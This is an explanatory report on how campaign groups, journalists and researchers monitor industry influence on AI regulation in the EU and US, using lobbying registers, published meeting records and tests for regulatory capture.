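# How civil society monitors industry influence on AI regulation in the EU and the US

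## What counts as capture of AI regulation, and how could outsiders detect it?

Governments in the European Union and the United States are writing rules for artificial intelligence, and the companies that must follow those rules try to shape them. Campaign groups, journalists and academic researchers monitor these efforts using lobbying registers, lists of officials' meetings, spending reports, legal requests for official records and occasional leaks from insiders. They want to know how much influence companies have, and whether it has shifted the rules away from the public's interest and toward the companies' own. Scholars call such a shift regulatory capture, and it is much harder to prove than influence.

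### Why lawmakers listen to lobbyists

Lobbying, which EU texts call "interest representation", means trying to influence laws or official decisions. In the traditional sense it covers only communication between lobbyists and officials, and national laws generally regulate this kind, according to the *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024) uses a wider definition, which also counts actions aimed at the media or the general public if they promote someone's interests in a public decision or an election. An advertising campaign in favour of data centres is lobbying only under the wider definition, so a register based on the traditional one would miss it.

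Lobbying is legal, and officials have good reason to want it, because companies that build AI systems know things about them that nobody in government does. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a former congressional staffer who recalled a hearing with people from a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and Congress got "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. An official who refused to hear such people would probably write worse rules.

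The OECD warns that when special interests dominate policymaking, governments may abandon rules that the public needs. They may also adopt excessive rules that protect established firms from competitors.

### A strict test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word "capture" for cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The two Harvard professors wrote after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when commentators on the left and the right saw captured regulators everywhere and few offered solid evidence. Anyone who alleges capture, they argue, ought to show:

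1. an account of the public interest, clear enough that others could prove it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Many accusations of capture leave out the industry's actions and intent, which are hard to document. A rule that benefits a company does not prove capture, because officials may have made a mistake or served the public with a rule that happened to suit the company too. A motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a quarrel between a murder victim and his son that neighbours overheard a few days before the killing. The quarrel is a reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him.

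Even a frank private document may not prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a prominent corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission could be made useful to the railroads and would come round to their view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected this to happen. The same caution would apply to a leaked email in which an AI lobbyist boasts of success.

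Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that a regulation does, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Capture can add rules or weaken them. Earlier scholars worried about companies that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. People make both accusations in AI policy, and Wei and colleagues note that companies sometimes allege capture themselves when it serves them.

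Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high standard may miss real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. That trade-off suits scholars better than campaigners, who have to decide whether to warn of capture while a law can still be changed.

### The rules at stake

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, with duties that rise with the risk an AI system poses. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate and adopt laws, then added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled that, during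 the negotiations, companies sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power before a model would count as advanced.

The Code of Practice sets out how makers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission published it in July 2025, after a drafting process in which companies took part. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) repeats other researchers' criticism that the drafters weakened the Code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Outsiders can judge the Code against the Act itself. In ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and regulation, Carpenter suggested defining the public interest by the statutes that elected lawmakers have passed. Carpenter had US laws in mind, but the same approach can be applied to the AI Act. Its aims include a high level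 of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so a Code that fell short of them would count as a shift away from the public interest. A critic would still have to show that companies caused the shift.

That yardstick fails when lawmakers change the statute itself, as they did with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends and delays parts of the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The main change is a delay to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, 2026). They will now apply from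 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (WKO, *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026*, 2026). The Omnibus also adds a restriction, a ban on certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, 2026).

Whether the delay harmed the public depends on what one thought of the original rules. Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify". *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". On that view, the law moved in the right direction but stopped too soon. Both sides could accept the same record of lobbying and still disagree about whether it shows capture. Carpenter and Moss do not rule out capture when an elected legislature deregulates,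 but they consider this less likely to meet their definition than deregulation by an agency, because voters can punish legislators.

In the United States, the dispute is over whether states or the federal government may regulate AI. California, Colorado and other states have passed AI laws, and leading AI companies and investors want federal rules to override these laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a provision against state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Birhane and colleagues call the order a ban, which overstates its effect, since an executive order cannot strike down a state law.

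Carpenter and Moss had already counted pre-emption among the ways to corrode regulation. They cite two federal banking agencies that used it in the 1990s and early 2000s to shield banks from state mortgage laws. Supporters of pre-emption reply that companies cannot sensibly follow different AI rules in every state. Birhane and colleagues class complaints about fragmented rules among the narratives that justify capture. But a complaint can serve a company's interest and still be correct, so classing it this way does not settle whether it is correct.

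### What researchers have found so far

In one of two studies that look directly at capture in AI policy, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts. No interviewee worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, from private meetings to salon dinners, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Nine interviews raised "information management", where companies withhold information about their systems or disclose it selectively. Only four experts called donations and gifts important at the time.

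Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, the kind of capture people usually mean in public debate about AI. Interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and no other goal in more than seven, so even sympathetic experts would struggle to agree on the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The sample is small and not random, and the interviews predate the federal push against state laws, so they are better evidence of how industry influence works than of how much there is now.

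Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest such as the revolving door between government and industry, market pressure, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and research. Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found, for a total of 249 instances. Influence over public debate and research and evasion of the law were the most frequent categories, and the most common argument in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

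The total depends heavily on which articles the team read. It drew 25 at random from stories it had collected because they concerned capture. The other 75 came from Reuters, around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the collected stories and 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Marking the articles also required much judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

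Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs and that their results cannot tie any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, none of the 249 instances is a case of capture on its own, because a company can lobby a minister or play down a risk without changing the rule. Birhane and colleagues still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but the count alone cannot support that. Monitors can use the study as a checklist of places to look.

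### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders can gather four kinds of evidence, each closer to meeting the strict test for capture than the one before. Spending is the easiest to find but the weakest evidence. It shows that an industry is trying to influence policy, but a company may spend most when it is losing. Records of who met which official, and when, show who had the chance to persuade and who did not. Companies' requests are stronger evidence because they show what the companies wanted. Private requests are especially valuable because many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, according to Wei and colleagues. The strongest evidence is changes to the rules, which monitors check by comparing successive drafts with what companies asked for.

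| Evidence | Tools that supply it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | EU Transparency Register (the EU's public database of lobbying organisations); quarterly reports under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act; election finance filings | What the money was for, and whether it worked |
| Access gained | Officials' published meetings; document requests | What anyone said in the room |
| Requests made | Replies to public consultations; document requests; leaks; legislative footprints | Whether officials acted on the request |
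| Rules changed | Comparison of drafts and final texts with companies' requests | Whether officials would have made the change anyway |

A legislative footprint is a published list of who was consulted on a law and what each party asked for. The OECD recommends that governments make footprints mandatory. Ordinary lobbying registers reveal much less. Of the 29 countries with a working register in the OECD's 2025 data, all require the name of the lobbyist or organisation, but only 12 require lobbyists to disclose which specific law or rule they are trying to influence.

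Agenda-setting, the channel that Wei and colleagues' experts named most often, mostly goes undetected by all four methods. Companies set the agenda by hosting workshops for officials on which AI harms matter, or by publishing voluntary safety commitments that lawmakers then treat as a starting point. One of the experts thought the period before anyone drafts a proposal might matter most, because it determines what the law will look like. If the first draft already suits a company, the company has no changes to request, so comparing drafts won't reveal its influence.

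## What does the EU Transparency Register show about AI lobbying, and how reliable is it?

Almost all public evidence about lobbying money in Brussels comes from one database, the EU Transparency Register. Lobbyists write their own entries, a small office checks some of them, and campaign groups add up the figures.

### How the register works

The European Parliament and the Commission set up the register in 2011. The Council joined under a new agreement, in force since 1 July 2021, whose title calls the register "mandatory". *Lobbying in the EU* (2025), a legal review, accordingly treats registration as compulsory. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a set of slides for lobbying professionals by officials who run the register, more carefully describes registration as voluntary but necessary for certain activities, such as meeting a commissioner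 or getting a pass to the Parliament. The agreement calls this principle conditionality. A company that doesn't need such access may lobby without registering, and nobody can fine it, because the agreement is not a law.

The agreement defines lobbying broadly, including advertising and open letters, but it exempts spontaneous encounters, legal proceedings and replies to an institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise. An engineer who answers the Commission's question about how a company tests its AI models is therefore not lobbying under the agreement, even if the answer shapes a rule. The agreement also generally exempts foreign governments, so the register does not record American officials' efforts to get the EU to soften its digital laws.

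The register held 17,269 organisations on 27 April 2026, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis from the Brussels office of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Companies and trade associations made up 47 percent of them and NGOs 27 percent. In 2025, 4,112 organisations joined, whereas only hundreds joined in most years of the previous decade. Kergueno attributes the jump mainly to new rules that required registration for more kinds of contact with officials, so it is poor evidence that lobbying itself increased.

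Each applicant chooses one of three categories, which determines what it must declare.

| Category | Who belongs in it | Money they must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Own or members' interests | Companies, trade associations | Estimated yearly cost of lobbying the EU, including payments to lobbying firms |
| Clients' interests | Consultancies, law firms | What each client paid, and which EU proposals or policies the work targeted |
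| Non-commercial interests | NGOs, think tanks, universities | Total budget, and each funder that gave more than €10,000 and over a tenth of that budget |

Non-commercial bodies have not been able to declare a separate lobbying budget since September 2021. A think tank's total budget pays for research, rent and events as well as lobbying, so it isn't comparable with a company's lobbying costs. Applicants also choose their own category, which lets some NGOs avoid naming their funders.

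Companies declare their lobbying spending in bands, such as €100,000 to €199,999. Meta's band, €10 million or more, has no upper limit, so the company could spend much more without its band changing. Companies may give a more precise figure, and the chemical industry's association, CEFIC, specifies €12.29 million.

Registrants must update their entries at least once a year, with figures for their last closed financial year. There is no common deadline, so the register mixes figures from different years. The figures also appear late. Most of what companies spent on lobbying during the final Digital Omnibus negotiations, in the first half of 2026, will not appear until they update their entries in 2027.

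A registrant that misses its update gets automatic reminders, and if it still doesn't update, it is suspended and then removed. Removal is also the main penalty for breaking the register's code of conduct, which requires lobbyists to give complete, accurate and up-to-date information. In serious cases the secretariat can bar a lobbyist from registering again for up to two years.

### How campaign groups add up the spending

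The register's website makes it hard to follow a company over time. The European Court of Auditors (2024) described one lobbyist that was removed from the register in May 2020 for missing its yearly update. It registered again in June under a new number, and its earlier record disappeared from the public site. The European Commission (2024) replied that older data can still be downloaded from an official portal.

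Monitors mostly use LobbyFacts, which has collected the register's data daily since 2012. Two campaign groups run it, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany. Its archive lets anyone compare a company's current declarations with those from years ago.

The two groups used it for their ranking of the biggest corporate lobbyists, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), published in June. They built it in four steps:

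1. They listed the companies and trade associations that declared €1 million a year or more on 11 May 2026, along with seven registrants from other categories that looked like trade associations. This produced 189 entries.
2. They left out consultancies and law firms, because a company's payment to a consultancy can appear in both entries.
3. They removed 16 entries as implausibly high. None of these registrants had a Brussels office or a pass to the Parliament, and most had met senior Commission officials rarely or never.
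4. They added up the lower end of each remaining band.

The remaining 173 entries totalled €381.75 million. The 23 technology entries had the highest declared total of any sector, at €73 million, followed by finance at €66.75 million.

According to the league table, tech spending has risen 57.8 percent since 2020, but that figure probably overstates the growth. The groups picked the biggest spenders of 2026 and looked up what the same organisations had declared in 2020. This leaves out companies that have dropped off the list because they cut their spending, for example from €2 million to €500,000, but includes those that joined it by spending more. This selection effect probably doesn't explain all of the growth, since Meta, Amazon, Apple and Qualcomm together declared €22.25 million more than in 2020.

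*Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports that a few months earlier, in October 2025, the same two groups put the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. That total covers the whole industry, including smaller spenders, while the €73 million covers only the 23 tech organisations that declare at least €1 million each. Because the dates also differ, subtracting one total from the other would give only a rough idea of what the smaller spenders contribute. Both figures are correct for what they cover, but a reader who compares the €151 million from 2025 with the €73 million from 2026 without noting this difference could wrongly conclude that tech lobbying spending has halved.

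### Why no figure isolates AI

Neither total isolates spending on AI policy, because a company declares one sum for all its EU lobbying. Microsoft's €7 million covers data centres, competition law and many other subjects as well as the AI Act. Registrants name the proposals they target, so a monitor can search for organisations that mention the AI Act, but they do not report how much they spend on each proposal. The register's list of policy fields does not help either, because it uses broad headings such as "digital economy".

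Companies outside the tech sector also lobby on AI. Manufacturers that build AI into regulated products have a stake in the AI Act, but their spending counts towards other sectors' totals. The tech sector's €73 million therefore leaves out some AI lobbying, and it also includes a lot of lobbying that has nothing to do with AI.

Consultancies' entries come closest to showing how much is spent on AI lobbying, because they list each client's payments alongside the proposals the consultancy worked on. But if a consultancy lobbied for one client on both the AI Act and data protection, the entry gives a single sum for both. For companies whose whole business is AI, the total lobbying budget is a fair estimate of spending on AI lobbying. Stieffatre names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among the firms whose recent arrival in Brussels has pushed up digital lobbying. Counting only these firms' budgets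 would leave out the AI lobbying of Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have far more people and money in Brussels.

The groups know more about how much attention lobbyists give AI than about how much they spend on it. They found that AI was the most lobbied topic of the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). AI lobbying may explain part of the rise in spending, but there were also disputes in the same years over the EU's new laws on online platforms and digital markets. The register doesn't show how much of the €38 million increase between 2023 and 2025 went to each topic.

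### Mistakes in both directions

Monitors have doubted the register's figures for years. In 2015 Transparency International found factual errors or implausible numbers in more than half of the entries and filed 4,253 complaints, according to Agence Europe's *Much of lobby transparency register inaccurate* (2015). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022), written with LobbyControl, listed hundreds more.

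The best-documented case began in February 2025, when the groups published their first league table. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) warned that Nestlé, Unilever and the fertiliser maker Yara could be under-reporting. The groups then complained that 28 registrants had declared too little or too much. According to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*, the secretariat investigated and confirmed that 17 had updated their figures, that it had removed seven from the register, and that four had shown their information was correct. Nestlé added €850,000 to its declared spending and Yara €600,000. The software company Oracle, one of the few tech firms named, had under-reported by an estimated €100,000.

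The groups calculated that their complaint changed declared spending by €47.7 million. Nearly all of the change was downwards:

| Change to the register | Amount |
|---|---|
| Added to entries that were too low | €2.45 million |
| Cut from entries that were too high | €23.1 million |
| Deleted along with removed entries | €22.2 million |

Corrections cut the register's total declared spending by almost €43 million. Nine companies and associations had declared too little, by about €270,000 each on average, while the 13 entries that were reduced or removed had overstated spending by about €3.5 million each. One of the 13 was Charleroi Entreprendre, which supports businesses around the Belgian city of Charleroi and had declared up to €2 million despite having no European Parliament passes and no recorded lobbying meetings.

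The groups published that result themselves, although it fits poorly with their main warning, which is about under-reporting. It doesn't refute the warning. The groups chose the 28 entries because they looked wrong, so the results are weak evidence about the other entries. Over-reporting is also easier to spot than under-reporting, because an obscure body that claims to spend millions stands out. Companies have a reason to declare too little, since a low figure attracts less criticism, whereas a small organisation gains nothing by exaggerating. Some of the 16 entries that the groups struck from the 2026 table had grown so suddenly that the groups suspected a mistake in updating the form.

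The €381.75 million total is probably too low, as the groups say, though nobody knows by how much. The groups delete implausibly high entries before adding up, which removes most of the known exaggeration, but companies that wrongly declare less than €1 million never make the list. The groups also use the lower end of each band.

Some of the newer suspicions about register entries are better founded than others. The European Biogas Association reported total lobbying costs of €50,000 to €99,999 but also €156,000 in payments to three outside firms in the same entry, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Leonardo, an Italian arms manufacturer, declared €300,000 to €399,999 for a Brussels office and the equivalent of seven full-time lobbyists, or at most about €57,000 per lobbyist. The case against ASD, an association of aerospace and defence companies, is weaker. It declared costs in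 the same range for the equivalent of 2.25 full-time posts, and explained that 18 of its staff spend between 10 and 50 percent of their time on advocacy. That is at least €133,000 per full-time post, which is plausible, even though the association holds 14 Parliament passes.

Among the big AI companies, Amazon is the clearest example of why the register's figures may be unreliable. In an earlier entry it declared €2.75 million, of which €2.13 million went to lobbying firms, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon's EU lobbying called into question again*. Campaigners doubted that the remaining €620,000 could cover the rest of its work in Brussels. Amazon now declares €9 million, up from €1.75 million in 2020, and this increase accounts for more than a quarter of the growth among the 23 tech organisations. If the older figures were too low, some of that growth comes from better reporting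 rather than more lobbying.

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which had more access than any campaign group, audited the register for the years 2019 to 2022. It compared all 12,653 entries as of 5 October 2022 with payments in the Commission's accounting system. It then examined 100 registrants in detail, along with the secretariat's checks on them. It chose these 100 for warning signs, such as empty mandatory fields or lobbying costs that did not fit the number of staff, so the error rate in the sample cannot be applied to the whole register.

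The register contained duplicate registrations, inconsistent or incomplete financial data, and entries missing mandatory information. The secretariat checked about 34 percent of registrants a year, partly in response to complaints and partly as staff had time. Its software flagged entries with inconsistent data, but staff did not systematically use those flags to decide which entries to check. The secretariat had about ten full-time posts, or roughly one for every 1,250 entries.

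From 2019 to 2021 the register's secretariat removed 24 percent of the registrants it checked, because they were ineligible or failed to correct their data. The share fell to 14 percent in 2022, after the secretariat began to screen new applicants. On average 990 lobbyists a year left the register after quality checks or missed updates. Only six of the removals resulted from complaints and investigations, and the secretariat barred one of those six from registering again.

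The removals therefore mainly cleared out dormant and ineligible entries, and seldom punished a lobbyist for misleading the public. The secretariat cannot impose fines, so a company the size of Nestlé either corrects its entry or loses its access to commissioners. Vicky Cann of Corporate Europe Observatory called it "pretty shocking" that Nestlé and Yara faced no penalty.

The institutions disputed parts of the audit. The secretariat of the Council of the EU (2024) replied that the data did not reflect the register's current quality, because the audit period fell mostly under the old rules and included the change to the new ones. The Commission also blamed the transition, in which more than 11,000 registrants had to fill in a new form by 30 April 2022. This explains some of the missing and inconsistent data, but the auditors collected their data five months after that deadline, and the 2025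 complaint identified errors worth millions of euros three years on.

The Commission also defended the register's voluntary design. It argued that lobbyists have an incentive to comply because they want access to decision-makers, and that it is unclear whether national registers with legal penalties achieve better compliance. Neither the auditors nor the campaign groups have shown that they do. Germany, for instance, can fine lobbyists up to €50,000, but the audit did not test whether German entries are more accurate.

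In February 2024 another EU watchdog, the European Ombudsman, found maladministration in how the secretariat had investigated two complaints (European Ombudsman's *How the Secretariat of the EU Transparency Register handled complaints* (2024)). According to the official reply, which the Ombudsman published, the secretariat uses all publicly available sources "within the limits of the powers conferred to it". This is a reasonable defence, but it is also an admission that the secretariat's powers are limited.

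### What has changed since the audit

Several of the gaps have closed. The register now shows the meetings that members of the European Parliament declare, which the auditors had found scattered across individual members' pages. It has displayed suspended entries since March 2023. The auditors also criticised the secretariat for having no rules of procedure, and the register's *Documents* page has listed a set since 25 August 2026.

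Progress on accuracy is harder to judge. The Commission and the Council's secretariat accepted the recommendation to check every registrant at least once every three years. In 2024 the secretariat checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries, according to Navarro and colleagues. By mid-November 2025 it had checked more than 6,000 applications that year, but only about 1,800 existing entries, roughly a tenth of the register. The rush of new registrants that made the register more complete seems to have left less time for checking existing ones. At the 2025 pace, a full round of checks would take about nine years.

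The agreement remains unchanged. It required a review by July 2025, and the auditors had timed their work to inform that review. The Council of the EU's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025) records that on 20 June 2025 the member states' delegations in the Council concluded that the agreement had produced a "well-working register" and needed no revision. Three weeks later, the secretariat sent the campaign groups the results of its investigation into their complaint. A company that understates its lobbying by hundreds of thousands of euros still risks little more than having to correct its entry.

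## What do published meetings with the Commission and Parliament reveal?

Monitors use the meeting records that the Commission and the Parliament publish to see whether officials met with a company, which declared spending does not show. Since late 2023 both institutions have required many more people to publish their meetings, so outsiders can now see far more of the contact between AI companies and officials. The rules still exempt some important contact, including the workshops that the Commission held before it proposed the Digital Omnibus.

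### Who must publish their meetings

For about a decade, only commissioners, their cabinets (personal teams of advisers) and directors-general, who run the Commission's departments, had to publish their meetings. They numbered around 400, according to *The European Commission increases transparency* by The Good Lobby, which advises non-profits on advocacy. Since 1 January 2025, lower managers, down to heads of unit, have also had to publish theirs. Kergueno puts the number of officials now covered at more than 1,400.

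The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) sets three duties for managers:

1. They may meet only lobbyists who are in the EU Transparency Register.
2. Within two weeks of a meeting, they must publish its date, place and subject, and the names of the organisations they met.
3. They must also publish minutes with the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions.

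The European Commission's parallel *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) sets the same publication requirement for commissioners and their cabinets, who could already meet only registered lobbyists.

The minutes are the most useful addition. Before 2025, a monitor could learn that Google had met a director-general about AI, but needed a document request or a leak to find out what Google wanted. Now the minutes should state its position. How much they reveal depends on the official who writes them, since "main points" is open to interpretation. They leave out the names of individual lobbyists. The European Ombudsman welcomed the new rules but asked the Commission to resume asking lobbyists whether they agree to be named. Without names, outsiders cannot tell from the record whether a company sent a former Commission official.

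Since 1 November 2023, all members of the European Parliament and their assistants have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Previously, only committee chairs and the members who steer a law through Parliament had to do so. Parliament adopted the change on 13 September 2023, after allegations that Qatar had unlawfully influenced current and former members. The vote was 505 to 93, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*. Members and assistants may still meet unregistered lobbyists, and they do not have to publish minutes.

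| Who | Registered lobbyists only? | What they must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners and their cabinets | Yes | Meeting details and minutes |
| Commission managers, from director-general to head of unit | Yes | Meeting details and minutes |
| Other Commission staff | No | Nothing |
| Members of Parliament and their assistants | No | Meeting details |

The officials who write the first draft of a law often rank below head of unit, so a company can meet them without leaving any public record. Freund, a Green member of the Parliament, argued that the ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists should apply to all Commission staff who work on political matters.

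### What does not count as a meeting

Both institutions publish only meetings arranged in advance. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that this excludes conference chats, email exchanges and unscheduled phone calls. At the time of the audit, the Commission counted video conferences and conference calls, but not phone calls between two people. Its 2024 decisions do not mention phone calls, but they define a meeting as an encounter that either side has organised, so a planned call may now count. The auditors recommended that the institutions also publish unscheduled meetings if lobbying took place.

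Like the register, the Commission's rules generally exempt contact with foreign governments. They also exempt meetings with member state authorities. Members of the Parliament, however, must publish their meetings with representatives of non-EU countries.

The Commission also applies the register's exemption for requested facts, data or expertise to its meetings, and this matters more for AI. The Commission publishes a record of a meeting about the AI Act if a lobbyist asks a head of unit for it, but may not if the head of unit invites the lobbyist to supply technical information.

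### What the counts show

Transparency International's Brussels office runs Integrity Watch EU, a free website that collects the published meetings of the Commission and Parliament and matches them with the Transparency Register. It counts each organisation at a meeting separately, so a meeting with five companies adds five to the total. These totals are useful for studying who gets access, but they are higher than the number of meetings that took place.

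Kergueno (2025) reported in *New data, more corporate access* that Integrity Watch EU recorded 5,813 Commission meetings between December 2024, when the current Commission took office, and early April 2025. About 8 percent of them (492) mentioned digital matters such as the AI Act or the enforcement of the EU's law on online platforms. Kergueno gave no separate figure for AI.

Over a similar period at the start of the previous term, the Commission published only 2,183 meetings. Most of the increase probably comes from the new rules, which cover about 1,100 more officials, rather than from more lobbying. The same caution applies to later totals. By 27 April 2026, the Commission had published 27,523 meetings, more than in its entire previous five-year term. The Parliament had published 63,518 in less than two years, almost as many as in its entire previous term.

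Large technology companies had 146 meetings with senior Commission staff between January and June 2025, and AI came up in 58 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. Amazon took part in 43 meetings, Microsoft in 36, Google in 35, Apple in 29 and Meta in 27. These figures add up to 170, more than the 146 meetings held, so some companies must have attended the same meetings.

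In October 2026 the Financial Times published the widest count, matching the register against meeting records from both institutions since the European election of June 2024. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports that Google and its subsidiaries had 302 meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any single European company. Google had 22 meetings about the digital omnibus, a package that covered personal data as well as AI. The Financial Times found errors and gaps in the records, checked some of its results by hand and called its figures estimates.

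The same count gives the environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment 431 and 410 meetings, both more than Google, although it is often quoted as proof that American technology companies dominate Brussels. Andersen notes that the two groups still failed to stop several changes to EU climate policy, despite having so many meetings. Transport & Environment says that it has become harder to meet members of the centre-right European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group. A count of all meetings would not reveal this, because it treats a meeting with a sympathetic backbencher the same as one with a member whose vote decides the outcome.

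NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' cabinets fell from 22 percent in the previous term to 16 percent in 2025, when companies had 40 percent and trade associations 29 percent. The Good Lobby (2026) cites these figures from an analysis by the news service Table.Media. The fall is better evidence of a real change than the growing totals are, because cabinets had to publish their meetings in both terms. The Good Lobby links the fall to the Commission's move from climate policy to "competitiveness", which would bring in more companies.

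It is harder to say what share of meetings would be fair. NGOs make up 27 percent of the register and a smaller share of the meetings, but the register includes many bodies that may seldom seek one. Officials publish the meetings they held but not the requests they turned down, so the records do not show whether NGOs asked less often or were refused more often. Only more frequent refusals would show that officials favoured business.

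Three companies that specialise in AI, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, were among the seven American companies with the most Commission meetings from 2025 to September 2026. The Dutch trade publication Emerce counted the meetings, according to Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*. Registered American companies averaged 5.5 meetings each and European ones 2.4. The gap depends on which companies are counted as American. Google, for instance, gives an Irish address in the register. Without the American groups that have European addresses, American companies had only 1.6 times as many meetings as European ones.

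### Whom companies choose to meet

The Parliament's records also help monitors see which politicians companies lobby. *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) uses data from MEP Analytics, a company that compiles public records on members of the Parliament. It reports that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had held 458 meetings with 206 members since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, compared with 46 meetings for the American government's mission to the EU. Big technology companies averaged 44.5 meetings a month, up from 37.1 at the end of the Biden presidency. The earlier average is a weak baseline because it covers only the first half-year of a newly elected Parliament, when members were still settling into their committees.

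Companies favoured the centre-right group, which accounted for 35.6 percent of all American organisations' meetings. Parties to its right hold 27 percent of the seats but had only 11.8 percent of the meetings. Meta departed from this pattern between December 2025 and January 2026, when it met the far-right Patriots for Europe more than any other group, according to Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory. Vranken thinks Meta is counting on the centre-right and the far right to pass deregulation together. The records do not show Meta's motive, but its choice of contacts changed while the digital omnibus was before the Parliament.

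Meeting records can also prompt questions about individual politicians. Aura Salla, a Finnish member who used to head Meta's EU lobbying, became the Parliament's lead negotiator on the data rules in the digital omnibus. Salla had 23 meetings with 21 American companies in 16 months. In February 2026 seven watchdog groups argued that Salla should have declared a possible conflict of interest, which would have triggered a committee vote. Salla replied that all the meetings were public and within Parliament's rules, and that Salla had had no ties to Meta since selling its shares in 2023.

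### Why the records are hard to search

To count the meetings where officials discussed the AI Act, monitors have to search the subject lines, which officials write in their own words. A search for "AI" would miss a meeting on the AI Act listed as "simplification" or "digital competitiveness", and it could include one about subsidies for data centres. The Commission used to sort its meetings by topic but dropped this field in 2024, Kergueno reported. The count of 492 digital meetings is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. Minutes could settle many doubtful cases, but someone would have to read them one by one.

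Parliament's records are also hard to analyse because members often type in an organisation's name instead of using the one in the register. Transparency International's own office may appear as "Transparency EU" or "TI Europe", and an automated search for the official name misses both. Only slightly over half of members use the official names, according to Kergueno. For the rest, analysts cannot reliably link a meeting to the organisation's category, headquarters or budget, so they cannot dependably split Parliament's meetings between business and NGOs as they can for the Commission.

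Andersen, citing the Financial Times analysis, reports that members of the Parliament have had about 29,000 meetings with organisations that are not in the register. Transparency International wants stricter rules on whom members may meet. Some of the meetings may have been with organisations registered under a different name, and others with embassies or public authorities, which generally do not have to register. The figure shows how much the Parliament's rules allow, but not how many meetings were with hidden lobbyists.

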